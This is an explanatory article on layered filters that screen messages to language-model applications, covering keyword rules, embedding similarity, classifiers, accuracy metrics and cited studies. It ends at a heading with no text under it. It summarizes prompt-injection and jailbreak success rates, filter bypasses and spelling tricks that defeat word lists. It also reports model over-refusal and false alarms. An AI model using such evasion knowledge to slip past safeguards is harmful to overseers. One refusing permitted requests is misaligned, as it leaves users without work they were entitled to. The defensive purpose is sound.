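# Layered detection of harmful and off-purpose inputs to language models: keyword rules, embedding similarity, trained classifiers and LLM judges

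## What is a layered input filter, and how is its accuracy measured?

A layered input filter is a chain of detectors that screens each message to an application built on a large language model (LLM) before the model answers it. It blocks requests that the provider's policy forbids, and often those unrelated to the application's purpose. The detectors that need the least compute run first, checking every message and deciding the clear cases. Those that need more compute check only the messages that remain. This kind of chain is called a cascade, and each detector is a layer.

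The filter runs on the provider's side, between the user's message and the model. (Many services also check the model's reply before the user sees it.) The model has usually been trained to refuse harmful requests, and a separate filter is useful mainly because this training makes refusal likely but doesn't guarantee it. *Exstill* (2026), a report by a chip designer with an interest in selling hardware for guard models, cites a 2025 result by Andriushchenko and colleagues, whose fairly simple attacks succeeded every time against a dozen leading safety-trained models. Newer models resist attacks better. According to OpenAI figures cited in the same report, an estimated 8.5% of attacks hidden in material that a model reads on a user's behalf succeeded against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% against its predecessor. Filters can also fail. *Exstill* reports that Nasr and colleagues bypassed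 twelve published defenses, most of them more than 90% of the time. A filter is best thought of as a second obstacle, useful to the extent that its weaknesses differ from the model's.

Another reason to use a separate filter is that a team can retrain it, without changing the model, when a new kind of unwanted request turns up after launch. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) make this point in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, which describes filters in use at Singapore's Government Technology Agency.

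### Harmful and off-purpose inputs

A harmful input asks for help with something the provider's policy forbids, such as making a weapon. An off-purpose input falls outside the application's task, whether or not it could hurt anyone. Chua and colleagues give the example of a user asking a healthcare policy chatbot for Python code. The code is harmless, and a general assistant would write it. The operator may still want to refuse, since it pays for the computing and since a chatbot that answers questions outside its task can give medical or legal advice that nobody approved.

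Some companies' chatbots have answered off-purpose requests. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens* reports that developers found Chipotle's ordering assistant would write Python, and that one of them built a tool to use it as a free language model. The Information's *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild* reports that Gap's shopping chatbot answered questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany, and that the start-up behind the software apologized.

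Either label can apply without the other. For example, a question to a pharmacy's chatbot about poisoning someone undetected is harmful but within the bot's subject. A detector needs the message and the provider's policy to judge harm, whereas to judge purpose it needs the message and a description of the particular application. That description is usually the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. Chua and colleagues write the purpose judgment as a function F(S, U) of the system prompt S and the user's message U, equal to 1 when U is irrelevant to the scope that S sets out. For the request for Python code, F is 1 with the healthcare bot and 0 with a programming tutor. The function has little meaning for an application whose system prompt invites chat about anything.

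When a bot's purpose is narrow, an off-purpose filter also catches many harmful requests. The Singapore team paired harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, with randomly chosen specialized system prompts, and the better of their two classifiers flagged 99% of the requests. That is useful to an operator, but it is weak evidence that the classifier recognizes harm, because with random pairing hardly any of the requests would have been on the bot's subject. Such a filter could still let through a request that is on the subject, such as the pharmacy question above.

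Refusal training covers off-purpose requests unevenly. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) turned open-weight models into 21 single-purpose assistants with system prompts that listed allowed and forbidden topics, then asked them 3,351 exam-style questions from unrelated fields. Qwen-3 (235B) refused 99% of these questions in English, while Llama-3.1 (8B) refused only 25%. The paper gives an average miss rate of 12.24%, which matches the mean of the three large models named beside it, but the mean over all twelve models in its main English comparison is about 30%. Mistral (24B) refused nearly every unrelated question but also refused about 27% of the questions it was meant to answer.

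### Four layers and three verdicts

A full cascade has four kinds of layer. Keyword and pattern rules match listed words or character sequences. An embedding layer converts the message into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts used in similar ways have vectors close together. It then compares the message with stored examples by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. A small classifier is a model trained for one sorting task and is far smaller than the model it protects. An LLM judge is a language model that takes the message, usually along with a written policy, and outputs a verdict. Many cascades use only two or three of these layers. A provider that runs its own model can use a probe as the low-compute layer. A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input instead of the text.

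Suppose a user asks the healthcare-policy bot for a Python script that sorts patients by insurance plan. The keyword rules find no listed term, but that is weak evidence that the request is acceptable, so the message goes to the embedding layer. Its embedding is moderately similar to those of the bot's usual questions, because it mentions "patients" and "insurance plan" but also asks for a "Python script". The small classifier then gives a 0.6 probability that the message is off-purpose, which is too uncertain for a decision. The LLM judge compares the request with the bot's written scope and blocks it, and the user gets a note about what the bot can help with. A question about whether a plan covers physiotherapy would probably have passed at the embedding layer, without reaching the judge.

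At each step the layer returned one of three verdicts: allow, which sends the message to the model; block, which refuses it; or escalate, which sends it to the next layer. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, give these verdicts an exact form in GuardChain, a cascade of pattern rules, a small classifier and a somewhat larger one. For a score s between 0 and 1, with higher meaning more suspicious, and a margin δ:

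- block if s > 0.5 + δ
- allow if s < 0.5 − δ
- escalate otherwise

With the default margin δ of 0.15, messages that score from 0.35 to 0.65 go to the next layer. A wider margin escalates more messages and costs more.

Other cascades give the early layer less power. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at the AI company Anthropic in which the first layer, which uses less compute, can only allow an exchange or escalate it to the second, and only the second can refuse. Both layers read the model's replies as well as the user's messages. A product with several checks in a row is not necessarily a cascade. Cloudera's *Comprehensive Guardrail run sequence* puts pattern and keyword matching first and an LLM judge last before the model runs, but the judge examines each new user message once, however sure the earlier checks were, so the sequence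 doesn't save compute as a cascade does.

### The face detector of 2001

Layered filtering is older than language models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on misuse detection at Google, traces today's cascades to a face detector described in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (2001). Viola and Jones designed it to find faces in photographs fast enough for live video. The detector examines small windows of many sizes across each image, and almost none of them contains a face. Their test set had 507 faces in about 75 million windows.

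They therefore start with a very crude test, a classifier that uses only two features, both comparisons of brightness between neighboring rectangles. It can keep every face in a validation set while letting through 40% of the windows without a face. It is a poor face detector on its own, but it takes about 60 processor instructions and leaves less than half of the windows for later layers. Windows that pass go to a slightly more complex classifier, then to another, through 38 layers in the full system. Rejection at any layer is final. The full cascade contains 6,061 features but computed an average of 10 per window, and it ran about 15 times faster than the detector that Viola and Jones took to be the fastest then available. They acknowledge that this earlier detector already used a fast network to screen windows for a slower one, so the principle was not wholly new.

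Two features of the design also apply to text. Viola and Jones set the threshold of each early layer to avoid missing faces, and accepted many false alarms in return. They also trained each later layer on the windows that earlier layers had wrongly let through, so the later layers had to classify harder cases.

### Measuring accuracy when harm is rare

Almost every detector produces a score, and someone has to choose a threshold, the score at which its decision changes. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 messages, 100 of them harmful. At the chosen threshold, its single-layer filter flags 95 of the harmful messages and 1% of the acceptable ones.

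| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Acceptable | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of unacceptable messages that the filter flags, here 95%. The other five are misses, or false negatives. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable messages that the filter flags, here 1%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are unacceptable, here 95 out of 10,094, or 0.94%, so the filter flags about 105 acceptable messages for each unacceptable one.

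The cause is the base rate, the share of all messages that are harmful. Writing it as π, with r for recall and f for the false positive rate,

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

With one harmful message in 10,000, half of the flags would be right only if the false positive rate fell to about 0.0095%, or one acceptable message in 10,500. Rates that low are possible in some fields. At one setting, the face detector found 93.9% of the faces with 167 false alarms, a false positive rate of about two in a million, so roughly three in four of its detections were right even though faces were scarce. Precision is also higher for off-purpose filters when users often stray from the intended purpose. If 5% of messages are off-purpose, the same 95% recall and 1% false positive rate give a precision of 83%.

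Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is nearly useless here because a filter that never flags anything would be right 99.99% of the time, more often than the filter in the table, which is right 99.0% of the time.

Researchers often report F1 instead, the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is low when either one is low, and for the filter above it is about 0.02. But F1, like precision, depends on the mix of harmful and acceptable messages, and test sets seldom have the same mix as live traffic. One test set in Majhi and colleagues' paper holds 3,196 malicious prompts and 100 acceptable ones. They point out that flagging every prompt in it gives an F1 of 0.985, while the best classifier in their main comparison scored 0.981. That classifier's precision was 98.7%, but the published figures imply that it flagged around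 40 of the 100 acceptable prompts, a false positive rate that would make a live service unusable.

The problem is milder on an evenly split test set, where flagging every input scores 0.67. Chua and colleagues tested a general text-comparison model on their balanced off-purpose data without training it for the task, and it scored 0.68.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Viola and Jones report that their face detector found 76.1% of faces with 10 false alarms and 93.9% with 167. An ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold, and the area under it, ROC-AUC, summarizes the curve in one number. ROC-AUC equals the probability that a randomly picked unacceptable message scores higher than a randomly picked acceptable one, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. It does not change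 with the base rate, which makes it useful for comparing detectors, but it also gives weight to thresholds that no service would use. Where harm is rare, only the part of the curve with very few false positives matters, and two detectors with the same area can differ greatly there.

Calibration is how closely a detector's stated probabilities match how often it is right. About 80% of the messages that a well-calibrated detector scores at 0.8 are unacceptable. Calibration matters more in a cascade than in a single filter, because a rule that escalates scores between 0.35 and 0.65 works only if the detector is reliable enough to decide the messages outside that range. A change in the base rate alone can make a detector poorly calibrated. If a classifier is well calibrated on data with equal numbers of harmful and acceptable messages, a score of 0.99 on that data means odds of 99 to 1 that the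 message is harmful. In traffic where acceptable messages outnumber harmful ones by 9,999 to 1, and nothing else has changed, the same score means a probability of about 1%.

The inputs a detector receives in use usually also differ from those it was trained on, for example in topic, phrasing or language. This difference is called distribution shift. In tests by Majhi and colleagues, LightGBM, a fast decision-tree classifier, had a recall of 96% when training and test prompts came from the same nine collections, but 26% when they trained it on four collections and tested it on the other five. A published recall figure therefore applies to a particular test set, and a team choosing a filter has to check how closely that set resembles its own users' inputs.

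### Why a first layer usually escalates

If the filter in the table blocked every input it flagged, it would refuse 9,999 acceptable requests to stop 95 harmful ones. If it escalates flagged inputs instead, this layer refuses no one, and a slower, better detector checks about 10,000 messages instead of a million. The escalation rate, the share of inputs that a layer sends on, is 1%. A false positive at this layer then uses computing time and briefly delays the user.

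Later layers can't correct the five misses, because the first layer has already allowed those messages. It is therefore worth setting the first layer's threshold well below what would be acceptable for a filter that blocks messages outright. If a lower threshold raised recall to 99% and the false positive rate to 10%, the layer would escalate about 100,000 messages and miss one. Cunningham and colleagues chose a threshold of this kind. They set their first layer to flag the vast majority of known attack examples, which sent about 10% of traffic to the more expensive second layer. They explain that because flagged exchanges get a second check, the first layer can tolerate more false positives and use a weaker model that is cheaper to run.

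An early layer can reasonably block a message on its own when its false positive rate is close to zero. An exact match with a known malicious string may meet that standard, but a single suspicious word rarely does, because acceptable messages also contain such words and outnumber harmful ones 9,999 to 1.

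## What can keyword and pattern rules catch?

Keyword rules look for listed words or phrases, and pattern rules look for text of a certain shape, such as a run of 16 digits. Both check the characters of a message, not its meaning, so the same text always gets the same verdict, and anyone can see why a rule fired by reading it. Rules are also fast. *FLAME* (Bakulin, Kopanichuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a list of about 100,000 phrases in a live medical chat service, where checking a message takes 4.3 milliseconds on average and uses a tenth of a processor core.

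### One message, step by step

Programmers usually write pattern rules as regular expressions, a compact notation for describing strings. For example, `\bghp_[A-Za-z0-9]{36}\b` describes one kind of GitHub access token, which consists of "ghp_" followed by 36 letters or digits. The `\b` at each end requires a word boundary, so the pattern doesn't match inside a longer word.

Suppose a customer writes to a health insurer's chatbot: "Does my plan cover treatment for a DRUG  overdose? My card is 4111 1111 1111 1111." (Payment companies publish this card number for testing.) A typical rule layer would handle the message as follows.

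1. It checks length and format. The message has fewer than 100 characters, far below a limit of, say, 4,000. A limit like this caps the cost of every later step and keeps messages short enough for later detectors to read whole, though it also turns away a customer who pastes in a long letter.
2. It normalizes the text. The software makes a copy in lower case, reduces the double space to a single one, and replaces typographic variants of a character with a standard form. It keeps the original as well, because capital letters matter in formats such as access tokens.
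3. It splits the copy into words and may reduce each to its base form, so that "overdoses" and "overdose" match the same entry. Bakulin and colleagues' system does this.
4. It looks up each word, each pair of neighboring words and each run of three. The nine words of the customer's question need 9 + 8 + 7 = 24 lookups. Each takes about the same time however long the list is, if the software stores the list as a hash table. Here "drug overdose" is on the list.
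5. It runs the regular expressions on the original text, and one of them finds the card number.
6. It carries out the action that the operator has attached to each matching rule, which might be to block the message, escalate it or mask part of it.

Normalization reduces misses but can cause false alarms. Once the text is in lower case, a rule meant to match "AIDS" also matches a question about hearing aids. Matching without word boundaries causes more false alarms. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) describes a harm score for model replies in which "harm" also matches "harmless" and "drug" matches "drugstore". In 1996, the same problem led AOL's sign-up filter to turn away residents of Scunthorpe, an English town whose name contains an obscene word.

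### Where rules are the right tool

Rules work best on strings that are unwanted because of their form. Card numbers suit them well because they include a check digit. The software doubles every second digit from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. The total for a valid card number is a multiple of 10, and the customer's number gives 30. Only about one random number in ten passes this test, so it rules out most order numbers and tracking codes that happen to have 16 digits. Access tokens with a fixed prefix and length are even easier to catch, since ordinary prose almost never matches their pattern.

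After such a match, it is often best to remove the string and let the rest of the message through. Cloudera's run sequence masks personal information after the keyword filter, so the data never reaches an outside model. The insurer's customer could still get an answer about coverage.

Exact matching also suits known strings, such as a leaked password or the full text of an attack that has already circulated. A third use is enforcing a policy that an operator must be able to explain to an auditor, because each block traces back to one line in a list, and deleting that line changes the filter's behavior predictably. Corll (2026), in *The Mirror Design Pattern*, argues that any detector that runs on every request should be fast, deterministic and open to inspection, and should not be able to take instructions from the message. Regular expressions always meet that last requirement, which a language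 model used as a judge can fail. Rules can also be useful later in a pipeline, as in Corll's, where they run after a small trained classifier.

### What word lists miss and what they block wrongly

Measured results vary widely, partly because the filters were built for different purposes. Bakulin and colleagues' list covers topics that a medical assistant should avoid, from terrorism to cooking. For *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) sent more than 107,000 comments through AutoMod, the chat filter of the streaming site Twitch, in channels that nobody else could see. Twitch describes AutoMod as machine learning, but in these tests it behaved much like a word list. The other two filters look for prompt injection, text that tries to override a model's instructions. Corll tested 75 hand-written patterns. In *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary,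 Ignore All Instructions*, Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), who work for a company that sells contract-review software, tested five patterns on legal contracts with planted instructions to an automated reviewer.

| Filter | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 100,000 phrases (Bakulin and colleagues) | 90.9% | 1.38% |
| Twitch AutoMod, strictest setting (Shukla and colleagues) | 22% | 16% |
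| Five patterns (Heimann and colleagues) | 22.2% | 0.29% and 0% of contracts in two collections |
| 75 patterns (Corll) | 14.1% | Not given; precision 99.2% |

The injection patterns gave few false alarms but missed most attacks. Heimann and colleagues' five patterns flagged two of 683 commercial contracts and none of 510 public ones, while two of the eleven trained detectors in the same study flagged more than 90% of the clean contracts in both collections. The study's recall figure is coarse because the attacks came from only nine templates, two of which the patterns matched. Corll's reported precision can't be right for the stated test set of 248 attacks. Recall of 14.1% means the patterns caught 35 attacks, so precision would be 100% with no false alarms and 97.2% with one. Despite this discrepancy, false alarms were evidently rare.

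The much higher recall in the first row is partly due to how Bakulin and colleagues built their list. They had a language model write messages on each banned topic, collected phrases of up to three words, and dropped rare and very short ones. Then they deleted every phrase that caused a false alarm on a set of 20,000 acceptable messages. The filter mainly screens the assistant's replies, which are probably more uniform in wording than what users type. Like a trained classifier, a word list can suffer from distribution shift. This one was built with text from a model called GigaChat Max. In tests with repeated attacks, adding the filter cut the success rate against that model from 27.7% to 3.8%, but only from 93.1% to 47.2% against Claude 3.5 Haiku.

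Most harmful messages that word lists miss use ordinary language. Shukla and colleagues found that 89.8% of the hateful comments AutoMod missed contained no profanity. When they replaced the names of groups with slurs for the same groups in 110 missed comments, AutoMod flagged all 110, though the meaning had hardly changed. On two collections of implied hate, its recall was only 6% and 7%. Altered spelling also defeats exact matching, and in the Twitch tests some alterations cut recall from 100% to 4%.

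A list can also target the wrong feature of a request. *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (2026) reports that rules matching the typical phrasing of known attacks on language models did not fire on any of 50 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful prompts. The requests asked for things like malware in plain prose, without any attack phrasing. An operator who wants to stop both known attacks and plainly worded harmful requests needs separate rules for each. The harmful requests are harder to list because people can ask for the same thing in many ways.

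Keyword lists work only in the languages they cover. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes using 795 English terms to count cybersecurity prompts in training data. The list missed prompts in other languages, so the count excluded them. The team also dropped 17 terms whose everyday meanings outside security caused many false alarms.

False alarms arise because people discuss harmful things for good reasons. *EGS* (Fei, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for school chatbots and gives examples of acceptable questions that contain high-risk phrases. One is "What are the legal consequences for teenagers who commit crimes?" Others are about how hate speech differs from free speech, how "killer T cells" attack infected cells, and how to "kill" a "zombie" process on a computer. A list containing "lethal" or "bombing" would also flag a nurse asking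 about a lethal dose or a reader asking about a bombing in the news.

To measure this kind of error, Shukla and colleagues had GPT-4o write educational or supportive sentences around 20 sensitive phrases. AutoMod flagged 98.5% of the sentences at its strictest setting and 89.5% at a looser one. On DynaHate, a collection of examples written to mislead hate-speech classifiers, it flagged 41% of the hateful comments and 41% of the harmless ones, which is no better than chance. These tests are deliberately hard, and the 16% false positive rate in the table would probably be lower in everyday chat.

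A keyword list can rank a harmless text as more harmful than a dangerous one. The harm score in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* gives 30 points to a polite refusal that contains "harmful", "illegal" and "address", and none to a dangerous answer that contains none of the listed words.

Small error rates also add up over a conversation. If each check has a false positive rate f and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. At a 1% rate, that chance is 4.9% for five user messages and nearly 10% if the five replies are checked too. Bakulin and colleagues found a smaller effect in live use, where the share of chats with a false alarm was about 1.8 times the per-message rate. They attributed the smaller effect to most real conversations staying on safe subjects, but still concluded that per-message figures understate what users experience.

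### Blocking, escalating and scoring

The example of the insurer's customer shows that the action a rule triggers matters as much as the rule itself. If "drug overdose" triggers a block, the chatbot refuses a question about coverage, perhaps from someone who needs treatment soon. A later layer might easily have recognized the question as acceptable, but the blocked message never reaches it. If the phrase triggers escalation instead, the next layer checks the whole sentence and can allow it.

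A match can also count toward a later score. "Drug overdose" would raise the score and "does my plan cover" would lower it, so neither phrase alone would decide the result. A classifier trained on word frequencies learns such weights for thousands of words. A simpler method requires more than one match.

Fei and colleagues use both strong and weak rules. Of about 20,000 listed terms, 350 block a message outright, and the rest apply only after a small classifier has checked the context. To rank the terms, they compare how often each one occurs in unsafe and safe examples:

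S(w) = [(U + α) / (U′ + α)] / [(V + α) / (V′ + α)]

Here U and U′ are the numbers of unsafe examples with and without the term w, V and V′ are the same counts for safe examples, and α, usually 1, prevents division by zero. Suppose a phrase occurs in 40 of 1,000 unsafe examples and in 1 of 1,000 safe ones. Its score is (41/961) / (2/1,000), or about 21, so the odds of meeting it are about 21 times higher in an unsafe example than in a safe one.

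If only one message in 10,000 is harmful, even this phrase would occur in about 250 acceptable messages for each harmful one. Fei and colleagues started with the top 5% of terms by score, then had experts remove phrases such as "commit crimes" and add others that the ranking had missed, partly in response to problems in live use. Their published tests measure the list and the classifier together, so they don't show how much the 350 blocking terms contribute.

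*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) directly compares blocking with escalating, though for training documents rather than live messages. To keep a model from learning about biological weapons, the researchers flagged any document with two or more terms from a blocklist. Removing every flagged document eliminated 9.36% of the documents in the final phase of training. When a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents first, only 4.96% were removed, so it cleared nearly half of what the list had flagged. Some of the cleared documents may have been dangerous, but the gap suggests that the list alone was discarding a lot of harmless biology.

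A list that blocks therefore needs different entries from one that escalates. *DialogGuard* (2025) describes lists that detect harmful replies and favor precision over coverage, leaving out ambiguous words such as "manipulate" and "secretly". This is the right choice for a rule whose result is final. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) instead favors coverage when filtering training data about hostile AI. Its blocklist was meant to catch all 230 relevant documents in a labeled sample while flagging less than 10% of the training data, and it includes terms as broad as "superintelligence".

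In O'Brien and colleagues' pipeline, more than 90% of documents had too few listed terms to be flagged and went into the training data without further review. This is reasonable only if the list is broad and has very high recall. Used this way, the injection patterns in the table would let through more than three-quarters of the attacks. A narrow list should therefore pass unmatched messages to the next layer instead of allowing them. Since nearly all messages are unmatched, the list will only slightly reduce the number that later layers have to check.

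## How well does embedding similarity separate acceptable from unacceptable inputs?

A keyword list misses any request phrased in words that nobody listed. An embedding layer can catch some of these requests because it compares texts by meaning rather than exact wording. "Will my insurance pay for a physio?" and "Is physical therapy covered?" have no words in common, but a good embedding model gives them similar vectors. Embedding similarity distinguishes subjects well, but it is much worse at distinguishing what people want to do with a subject, which causes most of its failures.

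### From text to a similarity score

An embedding model is a neural network that turns a text of any length into a vector, a list of numbers whose length is fixed. BGE-small, a widely used model with 33 million parameters, produces 384 numbers. The network splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a vector for each token in its context, and combines these into one, often by averaging them. Developers train the network on pairs of texts that belong together, such as two paraphrases, so that paired texts get similar vectors and unpaired texts get different ones.

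The cosine similarity of two vectors a and b is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching values and ‖a‖ is the length of a. Suppose embeddings had only two values. An insurer's stored question about physiotherapy is at (3, 4) and a new message is at (4, 3). The sum of products is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, both lengths are 5, and the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. For a request for Python code at (4, −3), the sum is 12 − 12 = 0, so its cosine with the stored question is 0. Doubling both values of a vector changes its length but not its direction, and leaves the cosine as it was.

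### Four designs

The simplest design compares the embeddings of the message and the system prompt, and flags the message if their cosine similarity is too low. This requires no example messages from the operator. But a system prompt describes a job, and users' on-topic questions don't necessarily resemble a job description.

A second design compares the message with the average of many acceptable messages, called the centroid. Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi (2026), in *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, built one for a Japanese chatbot that answers questions about export controls. They averaged the embeddings of 86 questions written by an expert:

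C = (1/N) Σ eᵢ

The filter refuses a message whose cosine with C is below a threshold. The threshold is the one that gave the highest accuracy on those 86 questions and 86 off-purpose ones. A centroid suits an application with one compact subject. If a bot covers two unrelated subjects with embeddings at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the centroid is (0.5, 0.5). Questions on either subject get a cosine of 0.71, while a message on neither subject gets 1 if its embedding points midway between them.

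Comparing the message with its nearest stored examples avoids this problem, because each subject can have its own examples. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) describes a variant in which the stored texts are the documents that the assistant searches for its answers. The system finds the passages closest to the question and refuses to answer if their average cosine similarity to the question is below 0.3. It later checks the reply against the same passages, with a threshold of 0.5.

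The last design trains a classifier on the embeddings. Logistic regression, the simplest common choice, computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

where x is the embedding, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. Plain cosine has no such weights, so it can't give more importance to the values that matter for a particular decision. The price is that the operator needs labeled examples of both acceptable and unacceptable messages.

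### The Singapore comparison

Chua and colleagues tested several of these designs on off-purpose inputs. They had GPT-4o write more than two million pairs of a system prompt and a user message, varying the subject, length and style. The user message was on topic in half of the pairs. Random seed words in the instructions made the pairs more diverse. They trained on a small subset and tested on 17,201 held-out pairs.

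The paper's two fine-tuned models are a bi-encoder and a cross-encoder. The bi-encoder embeds the system prompt and the message separately, then compares the results with trained layers. The cross-encoder takes both texts as one sequence, so it can relate each word of the message to each word of the system prompt. ColBERT, another baseline, keeps a vector for every token instead of one for the whole text. The last column below is calculated from precision and recall, assuming the test set is evenly split, and does not appear in the paper.

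| Method | ROC-AUC | Precision | Recall | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the system prompt | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 1% |
| Nearest of six stored examples | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 4% |
| ColBERT, not fine-tuned | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 28% |
| Cross-encoder, not fine-tuned | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 82% |
| Bi-encoder, fine-tuned | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1% |
| Cross-encoder, fine-tuned | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1% |
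| GPT-4o, instructed to refuse | – | 0.94 | 0.97 | 6% |
| GPT-4o mini, instructed to refuse | – | 0.85 | 0.91 | 16% |
| GPT-4o mini as a separate classifier | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 5% |

Plain cosine missed more than half of the off-purpose messages, partly because of its threshold. It ranked off-purpose and on-topic messages fairly well, with a ROC-AUC of 0.89. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold halfway between them would catch about 81% of off-purpose messages and wrongly flag 19% of the others. The study's threshold allowed far fewer false alarms. The six-example method has almost the same ROC-AUC, so its higher recall may come mostly from a looser threshold.

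At a false positive rate of about 1%, the fine-tuned bi-encoder caught 95% of off-purpose messages and cosine similarity caught 42%, so the threshold doesn't explain why the fine-tuned models did better. Most of the improvement came from training for the task, which raised the cross-encoder's ROC-AUC from 0.73 to 0.99. Both fine-tuned models took about 0.03 seconds per pair on an NVIDIA T4, a modest data-center processor. They also gave fewer false alarms than GPT-4o mini, which had no training examples for the task.

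These scores are probably too optimistic for live use, since GPT-4o wrote both the training and the test pairs. When Llama 3.1 405B wrote the test pairs instead, recall fell to 90% for the bi-encoder and 94% for the cross-encoder. On a smaller set of 326 pairs written by Gemini and Claude models, both had 99% recall. Many off-purpose messages were also about completely unrelated subjects, which makes them easy to detect. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that a language model's writing style may bias the data, and that they tested mainly English and only single messages. Their agency has used the filter internally since September 2024, typically with thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6, but the paper gives no error rates from that use.

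The results were weaker on JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful and benign prompts. The bi-encoder had an ROC-AUC of 0.92 and an F1 of 0.83, and the cross-encoder had 0.80 and 0.72. The cross-encoder also had lower recall on three collections of harmful prompts, for example 78% against 97% on TrustLLM. So the cross-encoder, which did best on data like its training data, did worse than the bi-encoder on unfamiliar data. But the JailbreakBench figures are hard to interpret because, as the paper describes the test, each prompt got a random specialized system prompt. Most of the benign prompts would then be off-purpose too. A perfect off-purpose detector would flag them, and those flags would count as errors.

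### Negation and reversal

"Give the patient the drug" and "do not give the patient the drug" are opposite instructions with nearly identical embeddings. One reason is that a negation adds or changes only a word or two, which barely moves an average over all the tokens, while a faithful paraphrase may replace almost every word. Another is that developers train and test embedding models largely on tasks, such as search, where a shared subject matters more than agreement.

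Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested how eight general-purpose models handle negation. For the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", the large BGE model gave a cosine similarity of 0.89 with a paraphrase and 0.94 with the headline's negation. Over a set of close paraphrases, the models scored the negated sentence as more similar than the paraphrase in 23% of cases. On a harder test, which combines negation with antonyms and offers three candidates, they picked the true paraphrase 59% of the time on average, compared with 33% for guessing.

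Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, examined a live system that uses cosine similarity to check whether a rewritten instruction still means the same as the original. The system isn't an input filter, but it depends on the same score. It was set to flag rewrites with a cosine below 0.60, and it missed all 56 that changed the meaning. One of them changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and had a cosine of 0.96. The system did worst on changes of strength, such as "must" becoming "should", and changes of quantity.

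A stricter threshold would hardly have helped, because the altered instructions scored between 0.83 and nearly 1, and 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99. No threshold gave a balanced accuracy above 0.58. Balanced accuracy is the average of a test's accuracy on each group, so guessing gives 0.5. Frias also tried nine embedding setups at five thresholds found in published software, from 0.30 to 0.95. Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.45 to 0.70, with a median of 0.525.

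The same audit suggests that embeddings shouldn't be dismissed, because test sets built from naturally written pairs make every embedding model look worse than it is. In such pairs, a reversal shares far more words with the original than a restatement does. The overlap in the audit's data (shared words divided by all distinct words in both texts) was about 0.72 for reversals and 0.06 for restatements. On these pairs, the ROC-AUC was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 comparisons, meaning that every reversal scored as more similar than every restatement. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with equal word overlap, the two strongest models ranked them correctly 79% to 90% of the time. The exact figures are uncertain because the samples were small, with ten pairs per condition, labels from one person and one live system. But users write naturally, so the difference in word overlap still makes a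 filter less accurate in practice.

### Topic mistaken for intent

If an operator stores "How do I get into someone's email account?" as an example of a harmful request, the filter is likely to also flag "How do I stop someone getting into my email account?" from a person who wants protection. The two questions score as similar because they are about the same subject in almost the same words. A check for off-purpose inputs can make the opposite mistake and miss harmful ones. An input's average similarity to the railway assistant's documents can't identify a harmful question about railways, because that question is also close to the documents.

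Cao's data indicate roughly how much a sentence's topic outweighs the rest of its meaning. When human raters judged two sentences roughly equivalent, the models still put the first closer to its own negation than to the second in 52% of cases. When the two sentences had little in common, the negation was closer in 99% of cases.

A classifier trained on embeddings can do better, but the improvement is easy to overestimate. In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) trained seven kinds of classifier on BGE-small embeddings of 13,000 harmful and 13,000 acceptable prompts. The best, a decision-tree method, had a recall of 95.9% and a precision of 95.2%. Logistic regression, which relies on a simple weighted sum of the 384 values in each embedding, came close, with a recall of 94.7% and a precision of 93.6%. Nearest-neighbor comparison on the same embeddings had a recall of only 86.0%.

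However, the harmful prompts came from collections of attacks on language models, and the acceptable ones from a general collection of everyday instructions. The two groups differ in subject and style as well as intent, so a classifier could separate them without detecting intent. A better test would include many hard negatives, meaning acceptable questions on dangerous subjects. Ahmed and colleagues mention that some of their acceptable prompts cover sensitive subjects, but they don't give a separate error rate for these. Overall, they report a 5.4% false positive rate for logistic regression, or about one acceptable prompt in 20. That is too high for blocking inputs on most services, though it may be tolerable for escalating them.

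The system's appeal is its speed. Embedding a prompt took 35 milliseconds on a T4 GPU, and the fastest classifier added about 2. The whole process averaged 53 milliseconds with logistic regression, although one request in a hundred took 326 or more. The paper compares this with 255 milliseconds for Llama Guard 2, a language model trained as a safety judge. That figure comes from earlier work, so different hardware may explain part of the gap.

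### Harmless framing around a harmful request

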